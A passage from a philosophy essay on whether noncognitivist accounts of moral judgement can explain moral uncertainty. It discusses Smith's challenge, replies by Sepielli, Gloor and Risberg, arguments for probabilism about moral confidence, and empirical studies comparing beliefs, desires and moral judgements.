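A person's choices determine only the product of a weight and a score. Suppose we mark the student's loyalty to his mother out of 5 instead of 10, so that staying scores 5 and leaving scores 1. To keep the balance between his two loyalties the same, we double the weight on this one, from 0.6 to 1.2. Dividing both weights by their new total, 1.6, gives 0.75 and 0.25. Staying then gets 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, and leaving gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. He still prefers to stay, by the same proportion as before, and he would make the same choices in every other case.

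This is harmless for the hospital. If the council records costs in thousands of pounds instead of millions, it changes the weight on cost to match, and nobody asks which weight is the real one. But a degree of certitude is supposed to be a fact about the person. Suppose the student is 0.7 sure that it will rain tomorrow. If his loyalty to his mother has a weight of 0.6, he is surer of the rain, and if it has a weight of 0.75, he is surer of his loyalty, although only the units have changed.

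The same problem arises for Ann and Ben, whose weights and scores have the same product. If the noncognitive state is only a set of concerns that guide choice, then they have the same concern about eggs, and Smith's objection applies again. The formula separates weight from score, but the noncognitivist still has to identify two different things in the person that these numbers measure.

A defender could point out that cognitivists can't read credences off choices either. The choices of a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness also reveal only the product of credence and choiceworthiness, and philosophers disagree about how to compare the units of different moral theories. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins lists these comparisons among the main problems for existing models of choice under moral uncertainty. The point about measurement is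 fair, but cognitivists think that Ben has a credence of 0.18 whether or not his choices reveal it, because they take a credence to be a separate state with its own role in reasoning. On the multi-objective reading, it isn't clear what the weight could be other than part of how much he cares.

The most promising way to separate the two numbers is to ask what Ben would want if he had no doubts. If he were convinced that eating eggs is wrong, he would be far more reluctant to eat them than Ann would be. The scale is how strong his concern would become, and the weight is the fraction of that strength it has now. This works for people who can be persuaded, but not for the dogmatist. Makins's later paper suggests including him by asking how much a person desires an option on the supposition that a given moral theory is true. The dogmatist can suppose that euthanasia is wrong even if nothing would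 make him believe it. For a cognitivist, this is like supposing that it will rain, but a noncognitivist would first have to explain what supposing that something is wrong amounts to. Supposition is one of the attitudes that Shiller thinks noncognitivists have yet to explain.

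## Views on which the challenge succeeds

If noncognitivists can't find two separate things in Ben for the numbers 0.18 and 10 to measure, they can either concede that moral judgements are beliefs or deny that Ben is unsure in the way Smith supposed. Philosophers have defended both conclusions.

### Giving up noncognitivism

MacAskill and colleagues treat fundamental moral uncertainty as a plain fact that any theory of moral judgement must explain. Their evidence consists of cases, including Alice and her £20 and a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. The government's members know that the tax will make people poorer now and benefit people in the future. They don't know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive today, so they don't know what they ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues think such doubt is normal, because ethics is difficult and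 people disagree about it widely.

Cognitivists can describe these ministers without adding anything to their theory. One minister might have credence 0.6 that future people matter as much as present people and credence 0.4 that they matter half as much. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that noncognitivists face considerable obstacles to matching this and cognitivists don't, but they don't claim to have proved that noncognitivists can never do so. The strength of their case therefore depends on how little the cognitivist has to assume.

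In a footnote, they admit that philosophers disagree about what degrees of belief are, and even about whether belief comes in degrees. They reply that this is no special problem for moral cognitivists, because everyone needs some account of what it is to be fairly sure of something, such as that it will rain.

But moral claims are unlike claims about rain in one important way. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, so that if utilitarianism is true, it could not have been false. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, asks what it could then mean to give utilitarianism a probability of 35 per cent. Several standard accounts of probability don't allow it:

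- If a probability is an objective chance, a necessary truth has probability 1 and a necessary falsehood has probability 0.
- If it is a frequency, there would have to be a series of cases in which utilitarianism was true 35 per cent of the time.
- If it is the confidence of a fully rational person, it may have to be 0 or 1 again, because such a person would arguably be certain which moral theory is correct.
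- If it measures evidence, and evidence works by ruling out possible worlds, no evidence can bear on a claim that is true in all of them or in none.

If moral truths are necessary, one of the two columns in Nora's table describes something impossible, yet she puts a large part of her confidence in it. So the cognitivist can't explain her doubt as confidence spread over ways the world might have been.

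The easiest answer is that the 35 per cent only measures how sure someone is. Sepielli agrees that people plainly have such intermediate levels of confidence, but thinks a theory of moral decisions needs more. Great confidence in his moral views doesn't excuse a Nazi, because what matters is whether he had good grounds for them. Sepielli therefore appeals to "epistemic" probabilities. Someone who says that utilitarianism is probably false expresses her credence rather than reporting it, and whether she is right doesn't depend on anyone's credence. Expressivists draw the same distinction between voicing disapproval and reporting it.

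It is hard to say what makes an epistemic probability correct. When we give a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads, we leave out facts about the future. Basic moral truths aren't about the future, and if people can discover all of them by reflection alone, it isn't obvious why any should count as less accessible than the rest. Sepielli finds it plausible that some moral truths are harder to know than others, but doesn't develop an account of why.

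Cognitivists can reply that mathematics raises the same questions. Its truths are also necessary, people discover them by reflection, and mathematicians are surer of some unproved conjectures than of others. If moral judgements are beliefs, whatever explains this should explain moral confidence too. Cognitivists therefore still have a good deal to explain, but they don't need a separate explanation for morality.

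How much of an advantage this leaves cognitivists depends on the theory of belief. If a credence is a disposition to bet, Ridge may be able to use the same account. If belief doesn't come in degrees, cognitivists too must look for something else that makes Ann surer than Ben, and their advantage largely disappears. Moral uncertainty is a reason to prefer cognitivism, but philosophers have to weigh it against the difficulty of explaining why moral judgements motivate people, which Smith regarded as the hard part for cognitivists.

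### Giving up moral uncertainty

Someone who is surer of noncognitivism than of Smith's premise that moral judgements vary in certitude can keep noncognitivism and reject the premise. MacAskill and colleagues call the result incredible, but it is less so when stated carefully. A noncognitivist who accepts it can agree that Alice hesitates, asks her friends for advice and lies awake, and deny only that she does so because she is partly confident of a moral claim.

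A. J. Ayer's emotivism leads naturally to the view that the challenge succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, noncognitivists think that moral statements don't ascribe properties to things and can't be true or false in any substantial sense. In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer thought that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the person stole the money, and that "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. A tone can't have a 70 per cent chance of being correct, although it can be more or less horrified.

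Ayer also held that when people seem to argue about values, they are arguing about facts, such as what someone intended or what an action caused. If they agree about all the facts and still have different feelings, they have nothing left to argue about. The same applies to a person arguing with herself. Once Alice knows everything about the bed nets, she may have weak or mixed feelings about giving, but she has no question left to answer. Ayer could accept this conclusion more easily than a quasi-realist can, because he wasn't trying to vindicate ordinary moral talk.

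Sepielli concedes part of the point, although he built the "being for" account to answer Smith. Ben Garfinkel, in *Realism and Rationality*, quotes him as writing in 2012 that "strictly speaking, there cannot be such a thing as normative uncertainty" if noncognitivism is true. On this reading, being strongly for mild blame has the same structure as being very sure that an act is slightly wrong, but someone in that state isn't literally unsure of anything.

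Garfinkel makes a similar claim about anti-realists in general. He was writing for the rationalist community, a mostly online movement concerned with reasoning well. Many of its members take a strong interest in moral uncertainty but deny that there are facts about what anyone should do. Philosophers usually discuss normative uncertainty as uncertainty about such facts, so Garfinkel concludes that a committed anti-realist could not have it.

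The word "committed" matters because people can be unsure about things that don't exist, as children are when they wonder what Father Christmas will bring, but not if they are convinced that there is nothing to be unsure about. Garfinkel's argument therefore works against Ayer and against error theorists, who think that moral judgements are beliefs and that all of them are false. But a quasi-realist says that there are things we should do and that we may be mistaken about what they are. Garfinkel roughly defines anti-realism as the view that there is nothing we should do or think. She would reject that view, so he can apply his conclusion to her only by assuming that her programme fails.

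Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to accept it well beyond morality. Garfinkel points out that people who reject normative facts also argue about which theory of rational choice is correct, and he compares them to an atheist who enthusiastically follows debates about which god is the true one. He adds that if there is nothing we should believe, it can't be true that we should believe anti-realism.

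### Whether a substitute is good enough

Sepielli's concession might seem only about words. If being for blame to degree 0.9 does everything a credence of 0.9 would do, it hardly matters whether we call it uncertainty.

A credence can give someone a reason to be careful. MacAskill and colleagues compare two cases from the debate about moral risk. Julia is thinking of speeding round a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing the road there, but if someone is, she will injure them severely. She should slow down, even though she will get to work slightly later. Harry is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dinner. He thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but if they do, eating the meat would be a grave wrong, and the vegetarian dinner would be only a little less enjoyable. If moral doubt is like doubt about pedestrians, Harry seems to have the same sort of reason for caution as Julia.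 MacAskill and colleagues argue that the practical conclusions are more complicated, but they treat the two kinds of doubt alike.

Julia should be careful because there may be a pedestrian round the corner, whatever she thinks. On Sepielli's account, Harry is weakly for severely blaming people who eat meat. Suppose he is for it to degree 0.1, the blame has severity 100, and the loss of pleasure has size 1. He can still multiply 0.1 by 100 to get 10, which is more than 1. But nothing in his case corresponds to the pedestrian. If he eats the meat, he goes against a weak attitude of his own, and it is unclear why the severity of the blame should make up for the weakness of that attitude. Garfinkel says he doesn't see how to convert debates about normative uncertainty into debates about these other states, or what would justify doing so.

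A quasi-realist would say that Harry does risk doing something gravely wrong. She can't say this if she has conceded that he isn't really uncertain. Sepielli's concession therefore removes the most natural reason for following the advice his formal account was meant to make available.

### Whether confident realists can be unsure

Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, argues that moral uncertainty is a problem for realists too. Realists think that there is a moral reality that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a morally uncertain person has only a vague picture of it. Gloor asks how she can be confident that this reality exists if she can't see it clearly.

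She might answer that a few moral truths are self-evident, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. These would show that there is a moral reality, much of which might remain hidden from us forever. Gloor finds the idea of permanently hidden moral facts unintelligible, because if we know that a fact is a moral one, we must have some idea of what would make it true, and then someone could in theory discover it.

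She could say more modestly that the self-evident truths are enough for realism, and that she is unsure only whether there are others. Gloor accepts this, but thinks the resulting view claims too little to be called realism. Near-universal agreement that torturing children is wrong doesn't show that harder questions have a correct answer, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people.

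Or she could compare herself to someone who sees a large grey animal behind some bushes. He doesn't know whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, but he is right to be sure that there is an animal. Early chemists and mathematicians also knew that they had found something before they understood what it was. Gloor replies that moral philosophy, unlike chemistry and mathematics, has no agreed methods for settling questions. There may be nothing more definite to discover in morality than the vague idea she already has.

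Gloor concludes that a morally uncertain person should either be unsure whether realism is true or be a confident anti-realist. He allows one trivial exception, for someone who accepts realism on the word of a philosopher she has reason to trust. Otherwise, he thinks, confidence in realism would require showing that careful people reasoning under ideal conditions would come to agree about morality, and he doesn't expect them to.

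Gloor separates the obvious moral questions from the hard ones too sharply. If torturing children is wrong because they suffer, then animals' suffering also bears on how we should treat them, and people disagree about that. So the clear cases are some evidence that the harder questions have answers, though perhaps not enough for confidence. His argument is also about what a realist is entitled to believe. It shows that a morally unsure realist would be overconfident if she were sure of realism, but not that she couldn't be sure of it.

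It doesn't help noncognitivists either, since people can have beliefs about things whose existence they doubt. Even if Gloor is right, the minister can keep her credences about future people, as long as she also gives some credence to the possibility that there is no fact of the matter.

### Three things that moral uncertainty might be

Gloor thinks the phrase "moral uncertainty" conflates several different conditions, and in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* he proposes three replacements.

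Some people defer to reflection, treating the values they would hold if they were perfectly wise and informed as having authority over their present ones. They aren't sure what these "idealized values" are. Gloor imagines someone reflecting on her values in comfortable surroundings, with unlimited time and a superintelligent AI adviser. This person could experiment on simulated copies of herself, for instance to see whether she would hold the same views if she had read the same philosophers in a different order.

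This resembles Lenman's improved self and has a similar limitation. Clara could be sure what she would value after all this and still wonder whether those values were right. Gloor can accept this limitation more easily than Lenman because he is offering a replacement for moral uncertainty, not an analysis of it.

Gloor also doubts that reflection always leads to a single result. A person has to decide whom to talk to, whether to alter her own mind, and when to stop, and these choices may affect her conclusions. If slightly different versions of the process would leave her with quite different convictions, her values are under-defined, meaning that the facts about her don't single out one set of values as hers. He compares morality to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways, and someone who wants to be "fit" may have to choose one kind because there is no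 fact about which is real fitness. People with under-defined values needn't be missing any information, so more thinking may not settle what they value.

Some people who are unsure about metaethics act as though there were objective moral truths. They suspect there are none, but feel that their actions would matter less if that were so. Gloor calls this wagering on realism. He thinks the wager gives an undecided person a good reason to keep an open mind. It gives much less reason to someone with firm moral convictions, since she would have to set aside something that matters to her just as much as an objective moral truth would.

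### Being unsure of noncognitivism

Uncertainty about metaethics may seem to give noncognitivists an easy way to account for moral doubt. Hardly anyone should be certain of noncognitivism, and whether it is true is an ordinary theoretical question, so people can have ordinary credences about it.

Suppose Ivy is 0.7 confident of noncognitivism and 0.3 confident that there are objective moral facts. She thinks that if there are such facts, there is a 0.5 chance that eating meat is wrong. One might multiply 0.3 by 0.5 and conclude that she is 0.15 confident that eating meat is objectively wrong, and therefore that she is morally uncertain whichever theory is correct.

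But noncognitivism applies to everyone's moral judgements, including those of people who doubt it. If it is true, Ivy's thought that eating meat might be wrong is a desire-like state, and her doubts about metaethics don't turn it into a belief. Her 0.15 would have to measure her confidence in something else, for example that God forbids eating meat. But she could be certain that God forbids it and still wonder whether it was wrong, just as Clara could wonder about her advisor. If Ivy instead describes the objective fact in moral terms, such as "a fact that makes eating meat wrong", the noncognitivist again has to explain what it is to be partly confident of that.

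Suppose Ivy is unsure whether noncognitivism is true. If it is false, her moral judgements are beliefs, and she is morally uncertain because she holds some of them with middling confidence. Someone who had never heard of metaethics could be morally uncertain in the same way. So being unsure about noncognitivism isn't enough to make Ivy morally uncertain.

Doubt about error theory, by contrast, can make someone uncertain about a moral claim. Suppose Ivy is sure that moral judgements are beliefs, and sure that torture is wrong if anything is, but 0.3 confident that nothing is right or wrong. Her credence that torture is wrong is then 0.7, and all her doubt comes from metaethics. This is possible because realists and error theorists agree that her moral judgements are beliefs. The distinction between cognitivism and noncognitivism therefore matters more here than Gloor's distinction between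 realism and anti-realism.

This kind of doubt is also a problem for the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, notes MacAskill's point that on nihilism, the view that nothing has any moral value, the value of an action is undefined rather than 0. If it were 0, Ivy could calculate the expected value of an action otherwise worth 10 as 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Since it is undefined, the second term has no value, and the sum is undefined too.

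### What one ought to do and what to do

Risberg combines cognitivism with a limited noncognitivism. He thinks that judgements about what we ought to do are beliefs, and that being unsure about them is being unsure about the truth. He holds this partly because noncognitivists have difficulty explaining certitude. But he thinks that a person can know everything about what she ought to do and still face the question of what to do, which he argues has no true answer.

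He starts from a puzzle about advice for the morally uncertain. Someone deciding whether to have a child may be unable to work out what she owes to people who don't yet exist. She naturally asks, "I don't know what I ought to do, so what ought I to do?" Philosophers usually reply that "ought" has two senses here. She doesn't know what she ought to do given all the facts and the correct moral theory, but they can tell her what she ought to do given her uncertainty.

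Risberg illustrates the problem with this reply using an example from Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, has to choose a drug for her patient John. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be, and her evidence supports C. An adviser tells her that she objectively ought to give A, subjectively ought to give B, and ought to give C in light of the evidence. Jill wants to know which of these really counts. If the adviser answers with a descriptive fact, for instance that most people follow the objective "ought", he misses the point. If he says that one of them is the one she ought to follow, she can ask in which sense of "ought", and the same conflict recurs.

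Risberg uses a thought experiment to challenge the view that a final "ought", which takes everything into account, settles what to do. Suppose that you could prevent great suffering by telling a lie, but it is a fact that, all things considered, you ought to tell the truth. The suffering turns out to be irrelevant. You might accept this and tell the truth, reject morality and lie, or be at a loss. Risberg thinks that all these reactions make sense. If so, knowing every truth, including every truth about what you ought to do, needn't settle what to do.

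Risberg therefore borrows Gibbard's account of plans and applies it only to this last question. A person answers it by forming an intention, and until she does, she is undecided rather than ignorant. Smith's challenge has little force against this limited noncognitivism, because indecision doesn't need a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody has to separate how sure someone is of an intention from how important its object is. Beddor's example of the person torn between surgery and philosophy fits this account well. So does the frustration of Sartre's student, if he is certain that he has two duties and can't decide which to fulfil. Clara's doubt about whether happiness is all that matters is a different kind of uncertainty, which Risberg can treat as an ordinary credence.

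A cognitivist might accept all this but deny that there is a further question. Gibbard identifies judging that one ought to do something with planning to do it, but a cognitivist can already distinguish the two, and can point out that people often fail to do what they think they ought. The person in Risberg's example who knows that she ought to tell the truth and still hesitates may just be reluctant. Risberg answers that she could sensibly ask, "Now what ought I to do?", and that his view explains what she means. This is some evidence for a further question, but "I can't bring myself to do it" might express her state equally well.

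His view also gives noncognitivists only part of what they wanted. It preserves the thought that facts alone never settle a practical question. But on his view a person can sincerely believe that she ought to give to charity without having decided to give or feeling any pull towards giving. Philosophers who became noncognitivists to explain that pull would still need an explanation.

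## Must moral confidence obey the laws of probability?

Smith's critics and defenders both write moral certitude as numbers such as 0.9 and 0.18, and most of them assume that these numbers behave like probabilities. Probabilism is the thesis that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the probability axioms. Cognitivists don't need to defend it separately for ethics, because if moral judgements are beliefs and rational degrees of belief obey the axioms, then rational moral confidence obeys them too. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril (2022) point out in *Empirical evidence for moral Bayesianism* that noncognitivists who explain certitude as belief in some non-moral claim don't need a separate defence either.

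Ridge's 2007 account has been put in this group, but it doesn't quite belong there, because his measure of moral confidence also includes a desire. Suppose Clara is 0.8 certain that her advisor would approve of a vegetarian diet and 0.2 certain that he wouldn't, and her desire to follow him has a share of 0.75. If we multiply each certainty by that share, she is 0.6 certain that the diet is right and 0.15 certain that it isn't. These add up to 0.75, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

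Noncognitivists who place certitude in the attitude itself have more to explain, because desires don't generally add up like probabilities. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the hot drink on offer will be either tea or coffee. If she is 0.7 confident that it will be tea, she has to be 0.3 confident that it will be coffee. But she can want tea to degree 0.8 and coffee to degree 0.7 without making a mistake.

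We could rescale her two desires by dividing the strength of each by their total of 1.5, which gives 0.53 and 0.47. These add up to 1, but nothing was wrong with her desires before we rescaled them, so fixing a scale, as Sepielli did with being for, is not enough.

According to Vallinder's *Bayesian Variations* (2018), Julia Staffel's *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019) divides the expressivist's task into two steps. The first is to find a feature of the moral attitude that comes in degrees, and the second is to state and defend rational requirements on those degrees. Few of Smith's opponents have gone beyond the first step. Staffel takes up the second by asking how the usual arguments for probabilism translate into two leading accounts that place certitude in the attitude. Vallinder asks whether the same arguments work for moral claims, but all his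 conclusions are conditional on cognitivism, so a noncognitivist has to go through each argument again.

### Bets that lose either way

Suppose Ava is 0.6 confident that lying is wrong and also 0.6 confident that it isn't. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays $1 if lying is wrong and another that pays $1 if it isn't. She considers 60 cents a fair price for each, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 20 cents either way. If she had been 0.4 confident of each claim, the bookmaker could have bought the same two tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1.

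Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. A person is open to one if and only if their betting prices break the probability axioms. The bookmaker can make money from Ava without having any opinion about lying, which suggests that the problem is the combination of her two levels of confidence.

One objection is that nobody can settle a bet about whether lying is wrong. Vallinder replies that many factual bets have the same problem. Nobody could settle a bet on how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died out, yet our confidence about that should presumably obey the axioms. The bettor also only needs to believe that someone reliable, such as God, will announce the answer. Ridge similarly thought that moral bets don't need a bookmaker.

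Noncognitivists face another difficulty besides finding a judge. The argument assumes that exactly one ticket pays, but if Ayer is right that moral sentences are neither true nor false, neither ticket pays. Ava then loses $1.20, but someone whose confidence levels are 0.6 and 0.4 still loses $1, even though they obey the axioms. The only way to avoid a loss is to have no confidence in either claim. Quasi-realists avoid this result because they accept that either lying is wrong or it isn't. But they can rely on that claim only if they can explain what "not" means in a moral sentence, so the argument depends on a solution to the Frege–Geach problem.

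A second difficulty arises if basic moral truths are necessary. If utilitarianism is true, someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket on its being false is certain to lose. The argument would then imply that anyone with any doubt about the correct moral theory is irrational. Vallinder borrows an answer from Anna Mahtani, who counts a loss as sure only if it would occur however we reinterpreted the non-logical words in the bets. The ticket against utilitarianism could pay if its words meant something else, so its loss is not sure in this sense. Ava's pair of tickets still counts as a sure loss, because it loses 20 cents whatever "lying" and "wrong" mean, given only the meaning of "not".

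The argument also needs each dollar to be worth the same to Ava, but how much a dollar matters may depend on which moral theory is true. David Christensen deals with this by considering "simple agents", who value each dollar equally and value nothing else. If such an agent's confidence makes each of several bets look fair, but together the bets guarantee a loss, her confidence is defective even if nobody offers her the bets. Christensen thinks the defect doesn't depend on her unusual values, so other people with the same confidence have it too. Vallinder accepts this argument for moral claims, provided that a person can rationally assess a bet while ignoring her moral convictions.

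This device is much less useful to a noncognitivist. Someone who values only money doesn't disapprove of lying and has no plan to blame liars, so on most noncognitivist views she makes no moral judgements and has no moral confidence to test. A cognitivist can describe her as 0.6 confident that lying is wrong and completely indifferent to whether it is. The noncognitivist has to test people who care about more than money, and for them the value of a dollar may again vary with the moral theory.

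The noncognitivist also has to explain why 60 cents is a fair price. A cognitivist can say that Ava is 0.6 confident of getting the dollar. If she is instead *for* blaming liars to degree 0.6, it isn't obvious why she should expect a dollar to that degree. Without a link between the attitude and the expectation, the attitudes don't lead to a loss. Someone who pays 60 cents for a cup of tea and 60 cents for a cup of coffee has spent $1.20, but she hasn't lost anything, because she has two drinks. Ridge is better placed than Sepielli on this point, because he explains certitude by what a person would risk. But he still has to explain why disapproving of lying should make Ava expect money.

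### Distance from the truth

Some philosophers dislike the Dutch book argument because losing money seems a practical failing, whereas probabilism is about how confident to be. James Joyce's alternative concerns only accuracy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) explains, the ideal confidence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared gaps between a person's confidence in each claim and the ideal.

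If lying is wrong, Ava's gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, so her score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it isn't wrong, the gaps swap places and the score is the same. Someone who was 0.5 confident of each claim would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases.

| Confidence that lying is wrong, and that it isn't | Inaccuracy if lying is wrong | Inaccuracy if it isn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
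| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Ava can work out, without knowing whether lying is wrong, that 0.5 and 0.5 would bring her closer to the truth. Joyce proved that whenever someone's confidence breaks the axioms, some alternative is more accurate however things turn out. No such alternative exists for people who obey the axioms. The person in the last row does badly if lying isn't wrong, but no alternative would be more accurate in both cases.

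The argument works only if accuracy is the only basic thing that makes confidence good or bad as confidence. Otherwise the more accurate alternative might be worse in some other way, for instance by fitting the evidence less well. Vallinder sees no reason to think this assumption is weaker for moral claims than for factual ones. He leaves open whether an expressivist can make sense of accuracy.

A quasi-realist can at least state the argument. On a deflationary (or minimalist) view of truth, like the one Ridge relied on, the ideal confidence that lying is wrong is 1 if lying is wrong and 0 if it isn't, and the sums in the table follow. She may well also agree that if lying is wrong, it is better to be confident that it is, which she treats as another evaluative claim.

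However, the arithmetic works for any numbers between 0 and 1, including the strengths of desires. Suppose we call a desire ideal if it is 1 for the drink that arrives and 0 for the other. The person who wants tea to degree 0.8 and coffee to degree 0.7 then scores 0.53 if tea arrives and 0.73 if coffee does. If she wanted tea to degree 0.55 and coffee to degree 0.45, she would score about 0.41 and 0.61, which is closer to the ideal in both cases. Nobody would advise her to want tea less for this reason, because a desire for tea isn't meant to match the drink that arrives.

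A noncognitivist who accepts a deflationary account of truth can repeat Joyce's argument, but she still has to explain why moral certitude should match anything, when it is a degree of an attitude that isn't supposed to represent how things are. If she answers that people ought to be confident of whatever is morally true, she has added a norm without explaining why it should apply to a desire-like state. Cognitivists, by contrast, can appeal to the ordinary idea that beliefs are supposed to fit the facts.

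Plans may do better than desires here, since an intention does seem to aim at being carried out. Goldstein has extended the accuracy argument to degrees of intention, and Beddor could use this result because he identifies certitude with degrees of planning to blame. Suppose Ava plans to degree 0.6 to blame liars and to degree 0.6 not to. A natural way to score her is by how far her plans are from what she does, so a lower score is better. She scores 0.52 whether or not she blames them, while plans of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way.

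That would be a reason for planning attitudes to add up as probabilities do, and it doesn't rely on moral truth. But it helps only if moral certitude consists in planning to blame, and the case of the lenient father still counts against that view.

### Probabilities from preferences

The third argument looks the most promising for noncognitivists, because it begins with preferences. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe her as if she were maximising expected value, using a probability for each possibility and a value for each outcome. The usual conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous, are:

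- if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C
- she can rank any two options
- if she ranks A at least as high as B, she still does so when we mix each of them with the same chance of some third option
- no option is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else

If these are requirements of rationality, and the only numbers that fit a rational person's preferences are probabilities, it seems that her confidence should obey the axioms of probability. Ramsey's way of measuring belief is an early version of this approach.

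But ordinary preferences are a poor guide to moral confidence. Vallinder notes that someone who would rather spend £20 on dinner than give it to charity may not think dinner is morally better, because they may not care much about morality. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) therefore starts from a ranking of which options are better given a person's uncertainty about value, and uses it to define what it means to give a theory of value a particular probability.

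Riedener wants such an account for a reason close to Smith's challenge. He argues that we need to know both how much weight a theory has in someone's rankings and whether it has that weight because she thinks it probable or because she thinks a great deal is at stake if it is true. Ann and Ben, who were equally reluctant to eat eggs, differ in this way.

In one of Riedener's examples, Raphael can use a pill to relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. He is unsure whether the speciesist view, on which Martha's relief matters more, is correct. We can illustrate Riedener's theorem (Vallinder explains the 2015 version) by adapting the case to involve two different pills. The first relieves Martha if the speciesist view is true, the second relieves Baldwin if it is false, and each otherwise does nothing.

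We first ask Raphael to suppose that God chose the true view by lottery. He says the two pills would be equally good if the lottery gave the speciesist view a chance of 0.8 and its rival 0.2. Since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4, Baldwin's relief is worth four times as much on the rival view as Martha's relief is on the speciesist view. We then drop the lottery and ask about his actual doubts. He says the pills are equally good if Baldwin's has only a 0.5 chance of working. If *p* is his probability for the speciesist view, then *p* × 1 = (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 4, so *p* is 2/3.

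The two answers separate importance from certitude, which the multi-objective account couldn't do. They also distinguish the two versions of Sartre's student. The student who is hesitating between two kinds of morality can suppose that God picked one of them by lottery, but the student who is certain of both duties can't, because he has no doubt about either duty for a lottery to settle.

But the method works only for someone who can suppose that a moral view is true as the result of a lottery. Riedener needs the lottery to avoid circularity, since he would otherwise be using Raphael's probabilities to define Raphael's probabilities. Vallinder says it sounds outlandish for a moral theory to have an objective chance of being true, but thinks the lottery story only has to make sense. A noncognitivist must explain what Raphael is doing when he supposes that the speciesist view is true, which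 is Shiller's problem again.

We can also describe someone as if he had a probability of 2/3 without having found a state of mind that the 2/3 measures. Riedener solves this problem by treating the representation as an account of what such probabilities are. That suits a noncognitivist, who could say that being surer of one view than another is just having rankings with this structure. She would then have to defend the four conditions as requirements on moral attitudes, without assuming that the attitudes are guesses about moral facts.

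Vallinder thinks the argument fails as a general defence of probabilism for moral claims even if cognitivism is true. It covers theories about which outcomes are better, but not theories about which acts are permissible. It also leaves out theories on which some values can't be compared, or on which one value always outweighs another. And it requires comparing what is at stake on different theories. Kant thought murder worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help a stranger, but it makes little sense to ask whether the first difference is larger than the second. Someone who takes Kant seriously therefore can't get her probabilities from this theorem. Riedener also offers a theory, Weighted Value Maximisation, that does without credences. But a noncognitivist who had only the weight of each theory to work with would again have one number where Smith asked for two.

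A different kind of representation theorem doesn't involve values. It starts from comparisons of confidence, such as Ava's being surer that murder is wrong than that lying is. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions for these comparisons, which he thought guaranteed that some set of probabilities would fit them. A counterexample in 1959 showed that they didn't, but later theorems provide the guarantee by using stronger conditions. One of de Finetti's conditions corresponds to the rule that probabilities add up. If neither A nor B can be true together with C, then someone is at least as confident of A as of B exactly when she is at least as confident of "A or C" as of "B or C".

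Vallinder suggests that an expressivist could read these comparisons as being more for one thing than for another. But preferences don't obey the condition. Suppose Jon values tea at 10, coffee at 9 and water at 0, and a café will serve him one of them, with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. He prefers tea to coffee. If he learns only that he will get tea or water, his expected value is (0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. If he learns only that he will get coffee or water, it is (0.6 × 9) ÷ 0.9 = 6. So he prefers "coffee or water" to "tea or water" without being irrational. An expressivist can use the theorem only if being for something behaves like confidence rather than like this sort of preference, which is what she was trying to establish.

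De Finetti's conditions also require a person to compare every pair of claims, and Vallinder doubts that rationality demands this, especially in ethics. Physicists know Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures, but nobody is likely to discover the exchange rate between happiness and equality, if both have value, with anything like that precision. He concludes that a rational person may leave some comparisons open, as long as she could fill them in without contradicting herself. A range of probabilities, such as 0.5 to 0.7, would then describe her confidence better than a single number.

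*Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* draws a stronger conclusion about another kind of comparison, such as the judgement that one act is morally better than another. It uses a formal result to argue that only a form of cognitivism in which moral beliefs come in degrees can give a plausible account of how people should reason with such judgements.

### How people answer

These arguments all concern rational people. Cohen and colleagues asked whether ordinary people's moral judgements roughly add up as probabilities do, and whether those judgements resemble beliefs or desires in this respect.

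Their first study, with 389 Israeli participants, compared beliefs and desires using 76 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to travel to India or South America. Participants moved a slider from "not at all" to "very much" to show how strongly they believed they would choose an option, or how much they wanted it. Each participant saw only one of the two options in each dilemma, so nobody could make the answers add up on purpose. The researchers averaged the answers for each option on a scale from 0 to 100, then measured how far the sum of the two averages was from 100. If India averaged 60 and South America 50, the score would be 10. Beliefs came significantly closer to adding up to 100 than desires did, whether or not the dilemma was important to people.

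The second study had 355 participants and added moral dilemmas, such as whether a country should admit refugees from Africa or send them back. Each participant answered questions about only beliefs, only desires or only moral judgements.

| | Average distance from 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 7.04 |
| Moral judgements | 10.75 |
| Desires | 16.62 |

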